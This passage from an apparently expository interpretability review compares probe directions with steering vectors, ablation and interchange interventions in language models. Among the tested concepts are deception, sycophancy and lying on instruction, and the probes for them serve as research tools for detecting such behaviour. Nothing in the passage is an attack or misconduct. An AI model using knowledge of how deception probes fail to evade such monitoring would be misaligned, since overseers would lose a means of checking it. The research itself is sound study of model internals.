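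| Mean difference, averaged | 0.654 / 0.13 | 0.737 / 0.72 | 0.802 / −0.92 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.554 / – | 0.686 / – | 0.847 / – |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 0.706 / −0.02 | 0.774 / 0.12 | 0.825 / 0.02 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.657 / 0.09 | 0.755 / 0.25 | 0.861 / 0.54 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the mean difference steered best. The results were less clear in a second deception test with only 54 examples, where the mean difference had the highest AUROC, at 0.992, and every direction's NIE was within 0.09 of zero.

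Bajwa and Poesio made two choices that favored the mean difference in their steering comparison. They used Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule, which shortens a probe's vector more the further its direction is from the mean difference. They also steered at the layers where the mean difference worked best, which they acknowledge is a mild bias.

For sycophancy, the mean difference detected best and logistic regression steered best, but the first result used the last token and the second used attention pooling. When tokens were averaged instead, steering with logistic regression had almost no effect.

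Bajwa and Poesio argue that averaging diluted the signal. In their dialogues, a professor states a belief, such as that 18 − 12 = 5, and the assistant's short reply either repeats the error or corrects it. The two replies follow the same template and usually differ only in the last content word. Averaging mixes that one informative token with about ten others, whereas the attention probe learned to weight it more heavily, giving it 38% of the total weight in one example.

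Dilution can't be the whole explanation, though. If the other tokens had the same average hidden states in both classes, averaging over them would shorten the mean difference without changing its direction. The vector was also long enough to have an effect, since at twice the strength it made the model's replies incoherent.

A confound may have changed the direction of the mean difference. Every sycophantic reply in the training data follows a false claim, but 29% of the candid replies follow a true one, because the researchers included cases of honest agreement. Hidden states early in the reply may reflect whether the claim was true. Averaging over the whole reply would then mix information about the claim's truth into the mean difference, just as formality entered the vector in the example above. Steering with the last-token mean difference would help test this.

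Other data suggest that the problem isn't specific to sycophancy. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered the same model with mean differences from complete replies that the model had written under instructions to be sycophantic or the opposite. The sycophancy score rose from 0.39 to 0.88 on a scale of 0 to 1 when they averaged over tokens, and to 0.69 when they used the last token alone. Averaging seems to help when the behavior runs through the entire reply.

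### Changing the model's judgment without changing its behavior

The NIEs in the table come from a judgment task. Bajwa and Poesio steer the model's hidden states while it reads someone else's conversation, and the model then answers YES or NO to a question such as whether the assistant was being deceptive. In a second test, they had the steered model write the assistant's reply itself. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 24 such replies from 1 to 10 on how strongly they showed the behavior.

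Steering often changed the judgment but had little or no effect on the behavior. On the real conversations, the high-stakes mean difference had an NIE of 1.34 at a strength of two, but the average rating rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. In the role-playing test for deception, the NIE was 0.35 and the rating stayed at 6.7. Steering had a larger effect on replies to prompts like those in the high-stakes training data, where the rating rose from 4.1 to 7.5.

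For sycophancy, the two tests give opposite results. At a strength of one, the mean difference pushed the model's judgment the wrong way, with an NIE of −0.92, but raised the sycophancy rating of its replies from 1.0 to 9.4. The replies' coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. The attention direction, which had the best NIE, left the sycophancy rating at 1.0. The reversal for sycophancy therefore holds only for the model's judgments. The mean difference was the only direction that made the replies sycophantic, and it did so only within a narrow range of strengths.

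A single model produced the ratings, and the researchers didn't check them against human raters. But a jump of more than eight points is hard to attribute to noise, and it appeared on both the training subjects and the arithmetic claims.

### When the examples point in different directions

Even without a confound, the mean difference can be a poor summary of the examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for warning signs in 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behavior or attitude, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each steering vector is the average of 250 activation differences between two versions of a prompt, one ending in the answer that shows the behavior and the other in the answer that doesn't. Steering succeeds on a test question if it raises the logit of the answer that shows the behavior relative to that of the other answer.

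The vectors worked on average, but they steered the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the format of the training prompts. Across datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Two properties of the training data predicted how reliable a vector would be.

One is how well the individual differences agree, measured by their average cosine with the steering vector. When they disagree, they partly cancel. If all the differences have length $L$ and their average cosine with the steering vector $v$ is $c$, then

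$$\lVert v \rVert = c\,L .$$

In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which would correspond to an average cosine of 0.5. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, which would correspond to an average cosine below 0.25.

The other property is how well the classes separate along the mean difference. The thesis measures this by the discriminability index

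$$d' = \frac{\text{distance between the class averages}}{\text{standard deviation within a class}} ,$$

with every hidden state projected onto the mean difference first. Datasets with a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

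Rewriting the training prompts didn't help much. Seven prompt formats, with and without instructions or worked examples, produced vectors with pairwise cosines as low as 0.07, but the vectors steered about equally well on average. Datasets that were hard to steer with one format were generally hard with the others, so the difficulty seems to come from how the model represents the behavior.

These results show where the mean difference steers badly, but not whether a probe would steer better there, because the experiments never steered with a probe. Logistic regression separated the two classes even in the least steerable datasets, but this means little because the thesis fitted and evaluated it on the same 1,000 hidden states, each with far more than 1,000 coordinates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests that logistic regression may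 be preferable when the classes overlap, because its direction then diverges from the mean difference. That divergence doesn't show which direction steers better.

Separation between the classes also has to be measured relative to the scatter within each class, as $d'$ does. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B and found essentially no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the raw gap between positive and negative examples. The raw gap can be large because of a strong confound, or because the hidden states vary widely anyway.

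### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of direction. Bajwa and Poesio used the mean difference for both detection and steering, but selected one layer for detection and a block of five for steering. A difference in estimator therefore can't explain any discrepancy between their detection and steering results.

| Behavior | Best detection layer | Best steering layers |
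|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

Detection peaked ten layers after the end of the steering block for high stakes and nine layers after it for sycophancy. A plausible reason is that a late layer can clearly represent a judgment that the model has already used, while an early edit still passes through most of the computation.

The best layer for steering can come before or after the best layer for detection. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. Detection peaked seven layers after steering in Qwen2.5-Omni and ten layers after in Phi-4-Multimodal, but nine layers before in MiniCPM-o. They report that steering in the better layers of Qwen2.5-Omni was 26 times as effective as steering at the best detection layer, but this compares editing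 four layers with editing one. When they edited a single layer in both cases, the ratio was about seven, and the better layer's effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

The distance between the layer where a probe is most accurate and the layer where steering is strongest can also exaggerate how much the two disagree. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering was strongest at layer 20, but the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by then and improved only slightly up to the final layer. Across layers, probe accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.36 to 0.55 in the three models. Results for speech recognition models vary even more. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.004 for speaker gender in Whisper, where the probe peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were one layer apart.

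The discriminability index, $d'$, seems to be a more useful guide to which layer to steer. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths for each of five behaviors in three models. In multiple-choice tests, the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Testing the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best raised the median to 97%. For longer replies, the medians were 89% for the highest-$d'$ layer and 100% for the best of three when vectors were averaged over tokens, but the highest-$d'$ layer gave only 33% with last-token vectors.

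This may work better than probe accuracy because accuracy reaches a ceiling. If the scores are Gaussian, a $d'$ of 5 gives an AUROC of 0.9998, so AUROC is almost the same for a layer with a $d'$ of 5 as for one with a $d'$ of 10. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the exact layer where it peaks is nearly arbitrary.

### Ablating a confounded direction

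A confound can cause more trouble for ablation than for steering. In the example with truth and formality, ablating the mean difference leaves 69% of any change in truth in place ($1 - 0.55^2$), because most of what it removes is formality. Ablating the Fisher discriminant leaves only 3%. A steering vector with the same confound can still work at a high enough strength, but ablation has no strength to increase.

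The results of a small independent study from April 2026 fit this account. It tested refusal and sycophancy in several open models, and in the main comparisons both the mean difference and a logistic regression direction could detect and steer the behavior. But the two directions sometimes had different effects when ablated. For refusal in Gemma-2, ablating the mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating the logistic direction lowered it. For sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the mean difference worked and ablating the logistic direction had no effect. For refusal in Llama-3, both worked.

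To check for a confound, the study removed the axis along which examples of the same class vary most, then recomputed the mean difference. For refusal in Gemma-2, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.54 with the old one, and ablating it lowered refusals by 17 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the cosine was 1.00, so there was no sign of a confound along that axis. The study proposes correcting the mean difference whenever this cosine is below 0.80, but that threshold is based on the same few models and two behaviors.

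The ablation failure in Gemma-2 shows that a direction can push a model toward or away from refusing even though removing that direction doesn't stop the refusals. Both directions had passed the steering test in Gemma-2, so this isn't a case of the mean difference steering worse than a probe.

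## What does the gap say about whether a model uses what a probe reads?

Adding a direction and removing it can give different results, as they did for refusal in Gemma-2, because they test different claims. Four claims are easy to confuse:

1. A probe can read the concept from the hidden states.
2. Pushing the hidden states along a direction changes the model's behavior.
3. Removing that direction changes the model's behavior.
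4. The model normally uses this information to compute its output.

The fourth claim is usually the one that matters, and no single experiment tests it directly.

### How the claims come apart

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a tiny network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output, twice the second value plus the third, always equals $x$. If we include a fourth hidden value that is always 1 and add it to the output, the output becomes $x + 1$.

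| Hidden value | Can a probe read $x$ from it? | Does pushing it change the output? | Does removing it change the output? | Does the network use it to process $x$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: $x$, ignored later | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second: always 0 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Third: $x$, copied to the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth: always 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first value shows that a concept can be readable and still fail all the other tests. The unregularized probes that read birth years but steered nothing may be an example. The second value shows that pushing along a direction can work even when the direction carries no information and the network never uses it. Removing the fourth value changes every output, even though that value carries no information about $x$.

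A model can also use a concept that fails one of the tests:

- **Reading:** Suppose two hidden values are each 1 or −1 at random, and later layers multiply them to find out whether they match. Any linear probe for the match has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, although a suitable cut-off can get three of the four combinations right.
- **Pushing:** If later layers only check whether a value exceeds a threshold, pushing it further above the threshold does nothing. Removing it does change the output, so a direction can also pass the removal test and fail the pushing test.
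- **Removing:** If two hidden values hold the same number and later layers take the larger one, removing either copy of a positive number makes no difference.

### Does weak steering mean that the model ignores the concept?

If a probe is accurate but pushing along its weights barely changes the output, the model may still use the concept. The heartbeat example from brain imaging shows why. Its two channels contain $s + b$ and $b$, where $s$ is the signal and $b$ is the heartbeat, and the best probe has weights $(1, -1)$.

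Suppose the later layers add the two channels. The total is $s + 2b$, so they use the signal, though less cleanly than the probe does. Adding a multiple of $(1, -1)$ raises one channel and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total stays the same, whereas adding a multiple of the pattern, $(1, 0)$, changes it.

Ablating the probe's direction has no effect either. It turns the hidden state $(s + b,\ b)$ into $(s/2 + b,\ s/2 + b)$, and the total is still $s + 2b$. A probe can therefore read a signal perfectly and fail both causal tests, even though the model uses that signal.

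If shifting the hidden state sufficiently far along the probe direction has no effect, the later layers probably don't weight its coordinates as the probe does. They may still use the same concept in another way. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best truthfulness probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models, so testing only the probe would have underestimated how much these hidden states can influence the answer.

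The prompt can also hide an effect. Shafran and Geva define a concept's expression as the total probability of the words associated with it. For a small push $d$, they show that the change in this probability is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jd)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jd) ,$$

where $Jd$ is the resulting change in the logits, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the push affects the output at all, and the third measures whether it favors the right words.

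The middle factor depends only on the prompt. It equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's words, so it is 0.5 when $P$ is one half and 0.01 when $P$ is one in ten thousand. Across 50 concepts, a low value of this factor reduced the effect by 95%. A direction can therefore seem to have no effect because the researcher tested it on a prompt where the concept's words were very unlikely.

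### Removing everything a linear probe can read

After the ablation in the heartbeat example, a new probe could still partly read the signal from the sum of the channels. A more thorough test would remove that direction too. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a language model that predicts a word using the text on both sides of it.

They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's representations, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier was at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

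The table gives the results for BERT's last layer when the model can see the word it has to predict. With nothing removed, BERT gets about 94% of words right.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
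| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for the task. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word accuracy is close to zero ($p = 0.87$). But six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing them. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, but guessing alone would get 86%. When the properties are ranked by how far each probe beats guessing, the correlation rises to 0.77.

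The losses are also hard to compare with each other, because the loss was always larger when the procedure removed more directions. For grammatical role, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions caused almost as large a loss.

The phrase boundaries are better evidence. A probe reads them far more accurately than guessing would, but removing them at the last layer doesn't reduce word accuracy. But accuracy did fall when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed the same information from middle layers. They suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer.

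Another limit is that the method removes only what a linear classifier can read, and later layers sometimes recovered the property. It can also remove other information correlated with the property. To check for this, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 74%.

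### Does successful steering mean that the model uses the direction?

The second value in the tiny network is always zero, so swapping it between two inputs does nothing. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that a swap along a different direction can still change the output through it. Suppose we leave out the fourth value and swap along the sum of the first two, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. When the source input is 5 and the base input is 1, the hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

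The output is the same as if the swap had replaced the network's own copy of $x$, but that copy is still 1. The difference between the inputs came from the first value, which does not affect the output, and the swap carried that difference into the second value, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward layer between these two groups of heads contributes little.

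The researchers nonetheless used DAS to learn a direction for the position signal in this feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
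| Feed-forward layer: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward layer: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect without the part that should be irrelevant, and swapping the whole layer doesn't help at all. The researchers could also find a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. So finding a direction that works in this layer is weak evidence of what the layer learned to do.

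Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that ordinary hidden states also vary in ways the next step ignores, so even a good direction can contain an irrelevant part. In the tiny network, the third value is the obviously good direction. Changing the input from 1 to 5 along only the relevant part of that direction gives an output of 1.8, so the direction keeps 20% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

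The same calculation leaves the suspicious direction with 40% of its effect, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The result also depends on scaling. Rescaling the relevant part to length one first lets both directions keep their full effect, because a network with a single output has only one relevant direction. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has hundreds, so the comparison is more informative there.

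Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 evidence. They regard a direction that changes only 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they note that a large relative drop in the model's preference need not change any answers. In their earlier paper, Makelov and colleagues answer the second point by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much effect would together change the answer. Both groups agree that the residual-stream direction works, and it changed about 70% of answers in Wu and colleagues' own run.

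Part of the disagreement is about what a successful swap should show. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that whether an unnatural hidden state is a problem depends on what the researcher is claiming. An edit that activates a normally inactive pathway is fine if the goal is only to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works. They found that edits along a mean difference can also produce unnatural hidden states.

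To test how often interventions work through such pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew when an intervention depended on them. The planted pathways did nothing on any of the ordinary test prompts. But when they trained DAS to switch a pronoun between "he" and "she", the planted pathways provided most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful swaps, except in a harder version where every neuron stayed within its usual range.

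In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their usual range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions the model uses, about 30% of DAS's successes in changing a verb's number depended on neurons leaving that range. These rates may be too low, because the researchers' check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range but their combined activity is unusual.

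DAS is more prone to this problem than the mean difference because it searches for directions that change the output. The mean difference is computed from hidden states alone, but adding a large multiple of it could still activate a normally inactive pathway.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when a direction affects behavior, only some of its parts may be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False".

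Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20. They fitted it by predicting the hidden states from the labels, with an adjustment for negated statements. That makes it more like a mean difference than the weights of a trained classifier, so the experiment doesn't directly test the gap between the two.

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. One ranking used the dot product of the probe's direction with each feature's writing vector. The other used the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap was 11% to 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is far more than chance would give, but most of the features that align with the probe are not among those the output is most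 sensitive to.

They then removed three kinds of features by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state. Removing 16 shared features, which ranked high on both lists, changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%.

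In a test on 800 statements, the changes reduced the share of factually correct answers from 40% to 33%. They switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers).

Tiwari and colleagues interpret the shared features as evidence for answering "True", so removing them makes "False" more likely. The effect of removing them shows that the features influence the answer. It doesn't show that the model checks whether a statement is true and then reverses the result in order to lie. If the model did this, removing evidence that a statement is true should, if anything, make "False" less likely.

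Another comparison shows that the probe itself was not a poor guide to behavior. All sets in the table except the last have 16 features. The probe shift is the relative change in the probe's score.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
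| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| The entire probe direction | 18.1% | – |

Removing the probe's direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction was causal. The features in the first row had almost as large an effect, and the researchers found them without using any information about the model's output. They chose the features that best reproduced the probe's score. A feature's contribution to that score depends on how active it is as well as how closely it aligns with the probe, so a closely aligned feature can matter little if it is rarely active. The experiment therefore shows, for one model and one layer, that alignment alone doesn't identify the parts of a probe that affect behavior.

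*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) found a sharper separation between the features that affect a toxicity probe's score and those that affect the next word in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered it from 103 to 41 without changing the most probable next word in any prompt. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in every prompt and left the score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of prompts.

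However, an unchanged next word is weak evidence that the model doesn't use information about toxicity. A model could detect an insult in a harassment report, continue the current sentence normally and use the information later.

### Mismatches in both directions

The experiments so far mostly concern concepts that a probe reads more easily than the model's behavior would suggest. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found the opposite. Their model is a vision transformer, not a language model, and it counts the black shapes in an image. It divides the image into patches, each with its own vector, and reads the answer from one additional vector, called the CLS token.

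They swapped vectors between images with different numbers of shapes and trained linear probes to read the total.

| Vector | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does swapping change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Last | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token | Last | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

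For example, they replaced a shape's vector in a one-shape image with the same shape's vector from a two-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, the CLS token probably already contains the count, so changing a patch is too late to affect the answer. A failed swap of the CLS token in the middle layers doesn't mean that the network never uses this token, because later steps may still overwrite it.

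Two differences between the tests may help explain why swapping vectors changed the model's answer even though the probe was inaccurate. First, the probe had to distinguish ten possible counts, whereas the clearest swaps only had to change 1 to 2 or back. With three or four shapes, swapping a single vector often moved the answer only part of the way. Second, swapping replaces the entire vector, including anything a linear probe can't read. The results still show that neither test can replace the other.

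### Which tests would support a claim of use?

Several tests together can make it the most plausible explanation that a model uses what a probe reads. The probe first has to read the right concept, and testing it on new data doesn't guarantee that. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies probes that seem to show, while a model is still reasoning, which answer it has decided on. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate in 97% of cases. A second probe, trained to read the final answer at the same point, was right in only 22%, close to chance.

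A probe may succeed at reading an answer because the model is about to write that word. This doesn't hold everywhere, since the final answer was the easier of the two to read in Qwen3-8B on a different task. Training a second probe for the most plausible alternative is a useful control.

The next step is to change the concept while keeping the hidden state as ordinary as possible. Swapping a component between two inputs that differ only in the concept is safer than adding a large multiple of a vector. The direction should be a mean difference from well-matched examples, or one trained for its effects and tested on new examples, because a failed push along a probe's weights shows little about whether the model uses the concept. A claim that the model uses it must meet both criteria by which Khorasani and colleagues judge an intervention: completeness, meaning the intended property changes,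 and selectivity, meaning unrelated properties stay the same.

Removing the concept should then do more damage than removing equally many random directions. If removing it has no effect, the model may have another copy, or may have used the information at an earlier layer. A failure can also come from the experiment. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but the attempt failed the checks they had set for it, so they didn't count the result as evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

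Finally, researchers have to show that the effect runs through the model's normal computation. They can look for the components that write the information and those that read it, and check whether swapping a whole component has a similar effect. They can also hold later neurons to their usual ranges, as Liu and Chen did, and see whether the intervention still works.

The residual-stream direction for name position in GPT-2 meets more of these standards than any other direction discussed here. It separates the two kinds of sentence, and swapping along it changes three quarters of the answers. The heads already known to send the position signal write to it. Its cosine with the gradient for the heads that use the signal is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

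The evidence for truth directions is less complete. Marks and Tegmark's vector for probable text also shifted the model's answers, so the model may have been using probability instead of truth.
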